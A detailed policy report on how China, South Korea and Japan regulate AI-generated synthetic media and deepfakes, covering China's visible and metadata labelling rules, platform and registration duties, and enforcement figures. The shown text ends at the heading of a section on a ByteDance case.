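# How China, South Korea and Japan's synthetic media rules have worked in practice

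## What counts as synthetic media and where a law can intervene

Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. It includes chatbot replies and restored family photographs as well as forged recordings of politicians, and most of it does no harm. Lawmakers worry about the part that deceives or degrades people. China requires companies to label what their AI services produce. South Korea prosecutes people over sexual deepfakes and, since January 2026, has also required labels from AI companies. Japan has relied on criminal laws that predate the technology and on an AI law that carries no penalties.

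A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Reuters' *Starting in 2020, China will require videos created using AI or VR* (2019) described deepfakes as hyper-realistic videos, but people now also use the word for still images and cloned voices. A sexual deepfake puts a real person's face, body or voice into sexual material without their consent.

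The more widely a law defines synthetic media, the more people have to comply with it. China's 2022 rules use the term "deep synthesis" for technologies that generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The English text, AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), lists six families of technique, which cover question-and-answer dialogue, music generation and image restoration as well as face swapping. A Chinese service that repairs old photographs therefore has labelling duties even if its images deceive nobody. South Korea's law on sexual deepfakes is far narrower. It covers only sexual material about real people, so it does not apply to a face swap in a comedy sketch.

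### Labels, watermarks and classifiers

In an ordinary case, a man asks a phone app for a video of a well-known doctor recommending a herbal supplement that he sells. The doctor has never heard of the product. The app produces fifteen seconds of convincing footage with "AI-generated" printed in a corner. This text is a visible label, a mark that a viewer or listener can notice. Chinese rules call it an explicit label.

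The app also writes a hidden label, which Chinese rules call an implicit label, into the file's metadata (data stored with the content, such as who produced it and when). The 2025 labelling measures, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), require this label to include the company's name or code and a reference number for the item. Viewers don't see the label, but a platform's software can read it when the file arrives.

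The app may also embed a signal in the pixels that is too faint to see but that software can detect. This is a watermark in the content, and sound or text can carry one too. China's measures encourage watermarks of this kind but require only the metadata. Journalists often call the mark in the corner a "watermark" as well, which obscures the fact that the two fail in different ways.

Suppose the man crops the corner, makes a screen recording of the result and posts it to a video platform. Cropping removes the visible label, and the recording is a new file, so it lacks the hidden label stored in the original. The signal in the pixels could survive both steps, although *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study from the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), warns that strong compression or software that rebuilds the picture can destroy it. The platform may then have only a classifier,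 a model that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. A classifier can miss fakes and can also flag human work. The OCPL study cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but 55% on real images that AI had partly altered.

### Four points at which a law can act

A law could apply to the company whose app generated the doctor's video, the platform that spread it, or the man who made and posted it. It could also give the doctor a right to have the video removed or to claim damages.

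Companies that offer an AI service, or providers, are the easiest to regulate because there are fairly few of them and they know that AI made their output. But a duty on providers tends to miss services abroad and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Platforms, the services on which users publish and share content, receive a video whichever tool produced it, but they have to infer its origin from labels, the uploader's word or a classifier. A strict duty to catch all synthetic media would push them towards flagging human work.

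Punishing the person responsible targets the intent behind the act, and using a foreign tool or one run at home is no defence. But punishment comes late, because investigators must identify who is behind each account, one case at a time. The doctor can get the video removed only if he finds out it exists and a platform, perhaps in another country, agrees to take it down. Removal does not affect copies that strangers have saved.

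China acts at all four points and places most of the duties on companies. Providers must put a hidden label in every file, and a visible one where the content could confuse or mislead the public. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and put notices beside AI content, while app stores must ask whether an app generates content and review its labelling materials. People who post AI content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove labels or supply tools for removing them. The rules do least for victims. The 2022 provisions require providers to run a complaints channel with published time limits, and providers that offer face or voice editing must prompt users to get consent from the person whose face or voice they edit. Victims who want compensation rely on general civil law, which protects a person's likeness.

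South Korea regulated individuals before AI providers. Its law on sexual violence makes it a crime to make or share a sexual deepfake and, since October 2024, to keep or watch one. Rules for providers came later, with the AI Basic Act, a general AI law. *"AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?"⋯법조계 대답은* (문, 2026), an iNews24 report on a law firm's seminar for games companies, describes a lawyer's explanation that the duty to label falls on developers such as OpenAI and Google and on businesses that build services on their models, but not on people who merely use the tools. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, but the government has suspended investigations and fines for at least a year. How the Act divides responsibility is still disputed, and *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화…"한국, 책임 주체·면제 기준 보완 필요"* (김, 2026) reports calls for it to spell out who is responsible when content is developed, operated and distributed.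 A separate law on false information, in force since July 2026, requires platforms with more than a million daily users to act on reports of fabricated material, and lets courts award up to five times the proven losses against news organisations and large channels, according to the Associated Press report *South Korean law targeting 'fake news' takes effect* (Kim, 2026). That law is not specific to deepfakes, though a deepfake could fall under it. Regulators also press platforms, many of them foreign, to remove sexual deepfakes.

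Japan also acts mainly on the person, using older laws. Prosecutors charge makers of sexual deepfakes under laws such as those against obscenity and defamation, and victims can ask large platforms to remove posts that infringe their rights. Both routes apply whether or not AI was used. The AI law puts little pressure on providers. The law firm White & Case's guide, *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, lists several duties on business, none carrying a penalty. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, reported that a government panel had outlined a bill to add penalties, but the change would barely touch synthetic media. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), a news site's account of the working group's draft, the new duties would cover high-performance AI that criminals could use for cyberattacks or for terrorism with weapons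 such as chemical or nuclear ones. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover other problems.

### The main instruments

| Country | Instrument | Adoption | Entry into force | Main point of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Provisions on online audio and video services | November 2019 | 1 January 2020 | Providers, platforms and users |
| China | Deep synthesis provisions | November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Providers |
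| China | Labelling measures, with a mandatory technical standard | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | Providers, platforms, app stores and users |
| South Korea | Sexual deepfake offence, in the law on sexual violence | March 2020 | June 2020 | People who make or share |
| South Korea | Amendment adding possession and viewing | September 2024 | October 2024 | People who make, share, keep or watch |
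| South Korea | AI Basic Act | January 2025 | January 2026 | Providers |
| South Korea | Law on false and manipulated information | December 2025 | 7 July 2026 | Platforms, news outlets and large channels |
| Japan | AI law | May 2025 | 1 September 2025 (in full) | Companies and government, without penalties |
| Japan | Outline of a bill to add penalties | November 2026 | Not yet before parliament | Providers of high-performance AI |

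These laws can have more than one date, which can be misleading. China issued its first rules on 18 November 2019 and brought them into force six weeks later, according to Mok's *Provisions for the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services* (2020). South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect a year after it was adopted. Press reports also give 21 July 2026 as a starting date, but that date is for a set of follow-up amendments. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) explains that these cover matters such as public bodies giving priority consideration to AI products, and support for people at a disadvantage in using AI. Japan's law came fully into force on 1 September 2025, according to 内閣府's official page, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. China's labelling measures, which take the opposite approach, took effect on the same day.

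### How to read enforcement figures

Police and regulators report totals that count different things. For example, a man might make 200 sexual deepfakes of ten colleagues and post them in a chat channel with 300 other members. The platform would report one closed account and 200 removals, or several times that many removals if members had reposted the images. Police may record ten offences, one for each colleague, or only three if the other seven never learn of the images or don't come forward. Once police identify him, the clearance rate for these cases, meaning the share of recorded offences with an identified suspect, is 100%, even if he is convicted a year later or not at all.

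In October 2024, South Korea made it a crime to watch sexual deepfakes, a change that can raise arrests even if nobody makes more of them. If one person shares such images with a group of 300 others, everyone in the group who watches them becomes a suspect, and arrests could go from one to 301. Arrests could also rise because of a bigger police unit, an enforcement campaign (a period of intensified policing or inspection that usually ends with an announcement of results), or an increase in crime. To tell these causes apart, it helps to know whether offences that were already illegal under the old law also rose, and whether police had announced a crackdown.

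South Korean police count *geomgeo* and Japanese police count *kenkyo*. English-language reports often translate both as "arrests", but the totals include suspects whom officers identify and refer to prosecutors without holding them in custody.

Chinese figures have a different problem, which is that they lack a denominator. In one two-month campaign, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, cleared 960,000 pieces of problematic content. OCPL compares this with the more than 130 million videos uploaded across the Chinese internet each day. Over two months that makes nearly eight billion videos, or roughly 8,000 for every item cleared. The comparison only gives a sense of scale, because most of those uploads broke no rule and the 960,000 items included violations unrelated to AI labels. It doesn't show what share of unlabelled videos the CAC caught.

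Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, wrote in February 2026 that major AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items in the system's first four months, and that big platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026), a translation of his article, contains no count of AI items that went out without a label. Calculating a compliance rate requires the total number of items that should have had labels, which is unknown, partly because platforms struggle to recognise unlabelled AI items. An auditor could estimate the rate by uploading a few thousand known AI clips and counting how many acquire a notice.

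Some totals have no clear unit because they count different things together, such as accounts and posts, even though one account can publish hundreds of posts. Rednote, a Chinese social media app, handled over a million cases of AI-related misconduct between January and April 2026, according to OCPL. More than 800,000 were AI-run accounts, and nearly 150,000 were fake posts.

While South Korea's suspension of fines lasts, the absence of fines under the AI Basic Act does not show that companies comply. 조 (2026) reported in the technology daily ETNews, in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, that 212 of the 461 online queries the help desk had received by September 2026 concerned the transparency duty, which includes labelling. These queries are a better hint, though they measure how many companies were unsure enough to ask rather than how many were labelling correctly.

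Four questions apply to every law in the table: who must act, what happened to those who did not, how people got round the rule, and what nobody measured. The text of a law usually specifies who must act, and court judgments and regulators' notices record some of the consequences. Evidence of evasion comes mostly from researchers and reporters who tried the tools. What nobody measured is harder to identify because no agency publishes a list of what it did not count. For China's labels, the largest unknown is the share of AI content that circulates without one. For sexual deepfakes, it is the number of victims who never go to the police, some of whom do not know that the images exist.

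## China's labelling rules and how a label travels with a file

China introduced its labelling rules in five stages between 2019 and 2025, and each new set left the earlier ones in force. The early rules required synthetic media to be labelled, and the later ones specified who must label it, where the label goes on an image, how tall its letters must be, and which field of the file must contain a label.

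### Five layers of rules

The 2019 provisions on online audio and video services covered only audio and video. They required services and users to put a conspicuous mark on "non-authentic" material made with deep learning or virtual reality, but did not define "conspicuous". They also barred both from using such technology for fake news. A platform that found an unmarked item had to stop circulating it until it was marked, and platforms had to run software that could recognise inauthentic audio and video.

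Rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022. They deal mostly with news feeds, search rankings and the software that assigns jobs to workers, but Article 9 extended the duty to label items before spreading them further, so that it covers any information an algorithm generates, including text and still images. A service that refuses to correct a breach or commits a grave one faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), according to the translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*.

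China's labelling rules since then rest on the deep synthesis provisions, which took effect on 10 January 2023. Article 23 contains the broad list of techniques described earlier. Article 16 requires providers to attach a technical mark to whatever their users produce, without hindering those users. Article 17 requires them to add a conspicuous label where the service might confuse or mislead the public. Article 18 forbids anyone to use technical means to delete, alter or hide either mark. China Justice Observer's legal database entry, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022), lists the provisions as valid nationwide.

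The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) added almost nothing on labels, since Article 12 requires providers to follow the earlier deep synthesis provisions. The measures matter more for their scope, which covers services offered to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface, and excludes research and in-house use. When a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against it.

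By then providers had to label content but had no specification to follow. The labelling measures of March 2025 and a technical standard provided one, and both have been in force since 1 September 2025. The standard is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), usually known as GB 45438-2025. It is mandatory, and Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes such standards as having nearly the authority of law. It can matter more to compliance staff than the law because it contains the measurements. In late August 2025 the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards also issued six practice guidelines, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025). The guidelines, which are not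 binding, explain how to write the hidden label into different kinds of file and how to detect synthetic content.

OCPL reads the 2025 measures as implementing the 2022 provisions rather than replacing them, and notes that the 2019 rules still govern audio and video that the newer measures do not fully cover. The 2025 measures contain no penalties of their own, and Article 13 refers breaches to existing laws.

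### Who owes what

Chinese rules call a company that supplies a model to other businesses a "technical supporter". The labelling articles in AGORA's text of the deep synthesis provisions name only service providers, so a company that only supplies models has different duties. It must keep its training data secure, review its algorithms periodically, assess the security of any tool that generates or edits faces and voices, and file with the CAC. Many companies are both suppliers and service providers. DeepSeek, for example, supplies models to other firms but also has to label the output of its own chatbot. The 2025 standard also counts a company that offers generation to the public through an API as a provider.

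Providers have the most duties. Besides labelling, they must verify each user's identity, for example through a phone or ID card number. They must also screen users' inputs and the resulting outputs, keep logs, and warn or suspend users who break the law. Their service agreements must explain how the labels work. When a provider follows these rules, the person who made a labelled file usually has a verified account.

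For tools that edit faces or voices, Article 14 requires companies only to show users the prompt described earlier. It does not require them to check that the user got consent, so a reminder on the upload screen would seem to satisfy it. OCPL's summary, that developers must obtain consent from the person whose likeness is edited, overstates this duty.

Since 2023, app stores have had to check that a deep synthesis app has completed its security assessment and filing, and they must refuse, suspend or remove any that breaks the rules. The 2025 measures also require them to check labelling materials. Once a file leaves the app that made it, the rules also cover platforms and the people who post on them.

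### Registration with the CAC

On paper, services register after launch. Under the 2021 algorithm rules, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file its details within ten working days of starting operation. The 2023 measures require generative AI companies to follow the same procedure and undergo a security assessment.

The filing process is stricter in practice. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers and describes two parallel tracks. The ordinary algorithm filing is largely a formality, but a public-facing chatbot or image generator then goes through a further filing for large models. The company submits a security self-assessment, its list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and opens test accounts for the provincial regulator.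 If the testers are unhappy with the answers, the company retunes the model and tries again. No company formally fails, but some may repeat this process for a long time.

Angela Huyue Zhang describes this as a registration system, while Matt Sheehan describes something closer to a licence, since regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's description for public chatbots and image generators, but they date from 2024, and the lawyers said that the procedure kept changing. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, and local regulators had registered another 435 applications or functions, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Many of the 435 use a model that another company has already filed.

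Article 12 of the 2025 measures requires companies to submit their labelling materials with their registry filings, so the CAC can inspect a label's design before the public sees it. It is unknown how closely the testers examine the labels, but the people Bit Wise interviewed expected them to concentrate on whether the model produces forbidden content.

### The visible label

Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions, to which the 2025 measures refer, determines which services need visible labels. It covers services that might confuse or mislead the public, and lists those that produce text imitating a human writer, synthesise or alter voices, generate or swap faces, or create immersive scenes, along with any other service that generates or significantly alters content. That last category is so broad that it removes most of the limit. An appendix to the standard gives text-to-image, music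 and text-to-video services as typical cases.

The list covers services by type, so an image generator will probably label a cartoon fox as well as a fake news photograph. An app that only sharpens blurred pictures may fall outside the list, but it would still have to give users a way to add a label. OCPL criticises the rules for not clearly defining what counts as confusing, and a company in doubt has a reason to label.

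| Content | Form of the visible label | Position | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small raised mark containing "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | Legible, no fixed size |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Letters at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken notice, or a rhythm of beeps | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
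| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture, optional later | Letters at least 5% of the shortest side, for at least 2 seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture, optional later | Letters at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Chat window or other interface | Words | Beside the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | On display continuously |

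A text label must include "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, and "generated" or "synthesised". On a phone video of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, the letters must be at least 54 pixels tall. The label need only stay on screen for two seconds. A fifteen-second clip can therefore run for thirteen seconds without one, and trimming the opening removes the visible label altogether.

The audio rhythm is four beeps, short–long, short–short, which is Morse code for "AI". Yu Yonghe, the CAC official whose article Geopolitechs translated, explained that a spoken notice can be too long for a short clip. He compared the raised "AI" on text to the trademark sign and to China's product certification mark. The rhythm and the raised "AI" interrupt people less than a full sentence would, but they work only if people learn what they mean.

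If a service lets users download, copy or export text, audio or images, the visible label must appear in the resulting file as well as on the app's screen.

### The hidden label

Every file of AI-generated content needs a hidden label, whether or not the content could confuse anyone. The label is a short string of text in the file's metadata, under a name that includes "AIGC", the usual abbreviation in China for AI-generated content. The standard specifies the label's fields.

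| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly AI-generated, 3 for suspected |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the provider |
| ProduceID | The provider's own number for the item |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform |
| PropagateID | The platform's own number for the item |
| ReservedCode1 and ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the provider and the platform |

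When the app writes the label, no platform has published the file yet, so the app enters its own name and number in the platform's fields too. A platform that later publishes the file puts its own details there. The standard allows only one such label per file, and Yu wrote that the label keeps only the most recent platform. He conceded that recording every platform would make tracing easier, but said it would cost more to store and process. An investigator who finds a copy on a fifth platform can therefore see who made the file and which platform spread it last, but can't identify the first four platforms from the label.

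For pictures, the practice guide places the string inside common file formats such as JPEG, PNG, GIF and WebP, and includes sample code for doing so. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025) summarises the scheme, which builds on XMP, a widely used metadata format.

The standard allows providers to put a digital signature in the reserved fields, which would let a platform check whether anyone had tampered with the label, but does not require one. If the fields are empty, the label is ordinary text that anyone with suitable software can rewrite.

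A document can hold a label in its metadata, but copied text has no metadata, so a paragraph that a student copies from a chatbot into an essay can't carry a label this way. The CAC considered requiring hidden signals in the wording of the text, but decided against it.

### What a platform has to check

When someone uploads a file, the platform must check it for the hidden label and then sort it into one of three categories. Article 6 of the measures, in AGORA's translation, sets a different notice for each category.

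If the metadata clearly identify the content as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers so. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the notice says that it may be AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice says that the content is suspected of being AI-generated. In each case the platform also writes the matching value (1, 2 or 3) into the metadata, with its own name and number.

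The strength of the notice depends on the type of evidence, sometimes with odd results. If a user declares that they used AI, the platform labels the post only as content that "may be" AI-generated. A picture with "AI-generated" printed in its corner, uploaded without metadata or a declaration, is labelled only as "suspected". There is some logic in this, since a printed mark is easy to forge and a platform can't verify a user's word. But a viewer who sees "suspected" can't tell whether the platform detected a printed label or relied on a classifier's estimate.

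Yu said explicitly that the system does not oblige platforms to detect synthetic content. Platforms must act when they find traces of it, but the measures don't state how thoroughly they must look. OCPL identifies the lack of an accuracy standard as a basic gap. The absence of a duty to detect fits poorly with the 2019 rules, which required platforms to deploy recognition technology for audio and video.

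The measures also give photographers no procedure for contesting a wrong notice. The closest provision is in the 2021 rules, which require recommendation services to run a general complaints channel.

### Output without a visible label

Designers, advertisers and film studios often don't want a caption across their work, and Article 9 lets them ask the provider for a copy without the visible label. The provider sets out the user's labelling duties and responsibility for later use in the user agreement, then supplies the copy and keeps logs, including who received it, for at least six months. The hidden label stays in the file.

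The exception covers only the delivery of an unlabelled copy to the user. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* includes the CAC's answers to reporters, in which an official explained that the user must declare the content and add a visible label before releasing it to the public. An advertising agency can therefore work on an unlabelled image for weeks, but must add the label before the campaign goes online. If a problem surfaces in the seventh month, the provider may have deleted the record of who received the copy. The rule sets no test for who may request an unlabelled copy or why, and providers have treated the exception quite differently.

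### One image from prompt to repost

Suppose Lin, who runs a guesthouse with almost no view, asks a Chinese app to generate a photograph of a sunrise over a lake, seen from one of her rooms. The image is 1,080 pixels wide and 1,440 high.

| Step | Who owes what | Visible label | Hidden label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin generates the image | The app must add both labels | In a corner, letters at least 54 pixels tall | Present, with value 1 and the app's name |
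| She downloads it | The app must make sure the file contains the visible label | Present | Present |
| She crops the bottom strip and brightens the sky | Lin must not maliciously remove a label | Gone | Present only if the editing software copies metadata |
| She posts it on a travel platform | Lin must declare it, and the platform must check the metadata | A notice beside the picture, if the platform has grounds for one | Rewritten with the platform's name, if it has grounds for a notice |
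| A blogger screenshots the post and uses the picture elsewhere | The blogger must declare it, and the new platform must check | Gone, unless the screenshot includes the notice | Gone |

It is unclear whether the crop was legal. The 2022 provisions forbid anyone to use technical means to delete a label, and don't mention motive. The 2025 measures forbid "malicious" deletion without defining the word. Lin could argue that she removed the strip because it spoiled the composition, which might help her under the 2025 measures but not under the 2022 provisions. If she had used an AI tool to repaint the sky, the company behind the tool would have had to label the result again.

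The notice viewers see then depends on Lin's software and whether she discloses that the image is AI-generated. If her editor kept the metadata, the platform must say the image is AI-generated, whatever Lin says. If the metadata are gone but she ticks the box, the platform tells viewers that the image may be AI-generated. If she doesn't tick it either, viewers see a notice only if the platform detects signs of AI generation, and a good image of a lake has few of them.

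The hidden label also makes the picture easier to trace. While it survives, it contains the app's name and an item number, which the app's records may connect to Lin's verified account. After the screenshot, only the blogger's account is left to trace. The blogger has a duty to declare that the picture is synthetic, but may believe that the lake exists and so not know there is anything to declare.

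### Why officials chose this design, and what critics said

The CAC gave disinformation as its main reason for the rules. It wanted users to be able to recognise false material, and it wanted to establish what is generated, who generated it and where it came from. Recent cases gave some support to this concern. During the National Day holiday in 2024, according to Geopolitechs, cloned-voice videos of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views. In January 2025 an AI image of a child under rubble spread after an earthquake in Tibet.

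Cost shaped nearly every technical choice. The CAC made watermarks in the content optional because watermarking remains difficult and might raise companies' expenses. Yu added that smaller websites lacked the skill to handle watermarks, and he gave similar reasons for not mandating detection. Regulators also tested the scheme with large platforms before adopting it and gave companies about six months to prepare. The resulting scheme is cheap enough for a small website to run, but people can get around it by taking a screenshot.

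The fragility of these labels drew the most criticism. An anonymous lawyer quoted by Geopolitechs doubted whether metadata and watermarks were effective, compatible and tamper-resistant enough, and whether platforms and regulators had reliable tools to identify unmarked content. The commentator Pan Helin told Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, that labels would struggle to separate real from fake as the content grew more lifelike, so detection had to supplement them. Yu has said that work will continue on watermarks, detection and getting platforms to recognise one another's hidden labels, with separate guidelines for AI agents and digital humans.

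Compatibility is also a problem abroad. IPTC, the body that maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, pointed out in *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements* that no globally recognised scheme exists for numbering individual pieces of content. IPTC has its own field for marking AI images, which Meta, Apple and Google use. China's standard lets each company issue its own numbers and puts them in a different field, so software that looks only for IPTC's field will miss the Chinese label.

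Objections about speech concern the rules around the label more than the label itself. The deep synthesis provisions pair labelling with a requirement that services keep to the "correct political direction" and a ban on content that harms the nation's image, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) also points out. Neither the provisions nor the 2025 measures make an exception for satire. Bit Wise warned that if registration works as a licence, it gives the state a strong means of social control, because officials can keep a model offline until they like its answers. Police could use verified accounts and item numbers to trace a fraudster, but also to trace someone who made a clip mocking an official.

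## China's enforcement through campaigns, company sanctions and courts

China's deep synthesis provisions, which include labelling duties, took effect in January 2023, but the authorities published little about labels for the next two years. The public record from that period consists mainly of registrations, removals by platforms and scattered police cases.

### Enforcement before the labelling measures

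Registration has the fullest record, because the CAC publishes lists of the services that have filed. The lists show which companies registered, but not whether they labelled their output.

Platforms did most of the removing. By December 2023 Baijiahao, the publishing platform of the search company Baidu, had deleted more than 15,000 AI-generated false news items and banned 489 accounts, according to the OECD's *Chinese Platforms Crack Down on AI-Driven Elderly Scams and Misinformation* (2023). Software writes the summaries in the OECD's AI incident monitor from press reports, so they are more useful for figures than for causes. Baidu could have deleted the items under its ordinary rules against false news, so it is hard to attribute the deletions to the new provisions.

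Police pursued individuals. In May 2023 officers in the north-western province of Gansu detained a man surnamed Hong, who had used ChatGPT to write false reports of a train crash killing nine people. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so there was no registered provider to hold responsible. The police relied on a broad public-order offence that long predates generative AI.

There is even less information on fraud enforcement. In a well-known 2023 case, police in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, reported that a fraudster had used a face swap on a video call to pose as a businessman's friend and obtain 4.3 million yuan (about $600,000), most of which they recovered. But using a cloned face to steal money is the same offence as other fraud, so the general fraud figures don't show how many prosecutions involved AI.

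The CAC began a larger, three-month campaign in April 2025, five months before the labelling measures took effect. The first phase targeted unlawful AI apps and poor labelling, and the second targeted impersonation, rumours and pornography (China Daily, 2025). In the first phase, regulators acted against nearly 3,700 accounts and more than 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), in addition to the 960,000 removals mentioned earlier.

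Shanghai alone reported more than 820,000 removed posts and about 2,700 AI agents taken down, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). If the city and the national regulator counted the same things, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of all removals. This is possible, since Rednote, Bilibili and the shopping company PDD are all based there. The national total would then have depended heavily on how much pressure one local office put on its platforms. The targets in Shanghai ranged from tools that undress people in photographs to unregistered AI services, so even this early total combined very different offences.

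### What the labelling totals cover

On 25 November 2025, twelve weeks after the labelling measures took effect, the CAC announced warnings, correction orders and app-store removals for mobile apps that had failed to label AI content. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* records the decision, which is the earliest known action under the measures.

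In February 2026 the CAC announced its first large enforcement total, with penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items on platforms including Weibo, Douyin (the Chinese sister app of TikTok) and WeChat. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) described this as the first major enforcement action regulators had disclosed since the labelling duty began, and attributed all of it to missing labels. TechNode gave a fuller list of violations, including invented stories, impersonation of public figures and false incidents. Many of the items were probably both unlabelled and false, so the total doesn't show how regulators treat an unlabelled picture that misleads nobody.

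Reports from the following weeks are harder to tell apart. OECD's *AI Algorithms Used for Content Suppression and Low-Quality Content Cleanup in China* (2026) counts nearly 40,000 accounts and 708,000 posts, covering low-quality AI content, misinformation and illegal activity. This looks like the CAC's Spring Festival campaign, for which a Hong Kong news agency reported 39,000 accounts. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* treats all 98,000 removals as punishment for a missing label, which is doubtful because the CAC's own 2026 totals include many other offences.

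Regulators run a separate programme for labelling short videos, which covers staged and fictional scenes as well as AI content. Between January and 12 May 2026, the CAC took down more than 520,000 fake, misleading or hard-to-verify videos and penalised more than 68,000 accounts, Yicai Global (2026) reported. In March, the CAC also told 12 major platforms to test and improve their labelling tools.

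The CAC followed with examples on 10 July, in *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026). Performers had posed as single fathers delivering takeaway meals with a child in tow, acted out quarrels between wives and mothers-in-law, and invented rescues of stranded strangers. The CAC did not mention AI in any of these examples. Over about two months, platforms had removed 241,000 videos, penalised 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added labels about 1,275,000 times. Platforms usually fixed the label and left the video up, making roughly five corrections for every removal. These figures are the best evidence of ordinary labelling work in the Chinese record.

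The largest totals come from a four-month campaign that the CAC announced on 30 April 2026. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists targets including disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of classic literature, and "digital swill", the official term for low-grade AI content with muddled logic or harmful values.

Poor labelling was one of several targets in the first phase of the campaign, alongside unregistered models, weak safety filters and the poisoning of AI training data. The CAC reported in July, in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), that regulators had acted against 14,000 AI products, more than six million items and 26,000 accounts. Regulators also took down 1,300 AI goods on sale and nine open-source datasets.

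For the second phase, the CAC reported enforcement totals of 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 sites and apps in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The September notice groups its examples under seven headings: altered classics and digital swill, false information, impersonation, violence and vulgarity, harm to minors, fake engagement by automated accounts, and AI products with sexual or otherwise harmful content. Missing labels are not among them, so the 5.61 million is not a labelling figure. The notice mentions labelling only in a passage on how chatbots such as Doubao and Qwen had tightened their compliance.

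| Announced | Accounts | Items removed | What the total covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Nearly 3,700 | 960,000 | First phase of the 2025 campaign against AI misuse |
| February 2026 | 13,421 | 543,000 | Unlabelled AI content, including invented stories and impersonation |
| March 2026 | Nearly 40,000 | 708,000 | Low-quality AI content, misinformation and illegal activity |
| 12 May 2026 | 68,000 | 520,000 | Fake, misleading or hard-to-verify short videos since January |
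| 6 July 2026 | 26,000 | 6 million | First phase of the 2026 campaign, with labelling one target among several |
| 10 July 2026 | 21,000 | 241,000 | Short videos that broke labelling rules, with staged fiction as the examples |
| 2 September 2026 | 49,000 | 5.61 million | Second phase of the 2026 campaign |
| 2 November 2026 | More than 30 | 11,000 | AI-altered classics on some large platforms, October only |
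| 2 December 2026 | More than 30 | 9,400 | AI-altered classics on some large platforms, November only |

The counts for the two phases of the 2026 campaign appear to be separate, since the September notice gives fewer items and products than the July one. 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) also reports them separately. Together they total about 11.6 million items and 75,000 accounts. Adding the other rows could count some cases twice, because the May figure runs from January and could include videos already counted in February, and the two July figures cover some of the same weeks.

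The increase from 960,000 items in one phase to six million in another could have happened without regulators becoming stricter or putting in more effort. People in China made more than two billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, fourteen times as many as the year before, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). The CAC also added new targets.

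The last two rows come from the National Radio and Television Administration, the broadcasting regulator. It ran a one-month campaign in January 2026 against AI remakes that alter classic novels, historical dramas and stories of revolutionary heroes, and made the work permanent on 1 February. The October figure is from *持续整治“AI魔改” 10月清理违规视频1.1万余条* (李, 2026) and the November figure is from *持续整治“AI魔改” 11月清理违规视频近9400条* (李, 2026). These removals have little to do with labels, because the regulator objects to how the videos change the original works.

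### The ByteDance case and the missing fines

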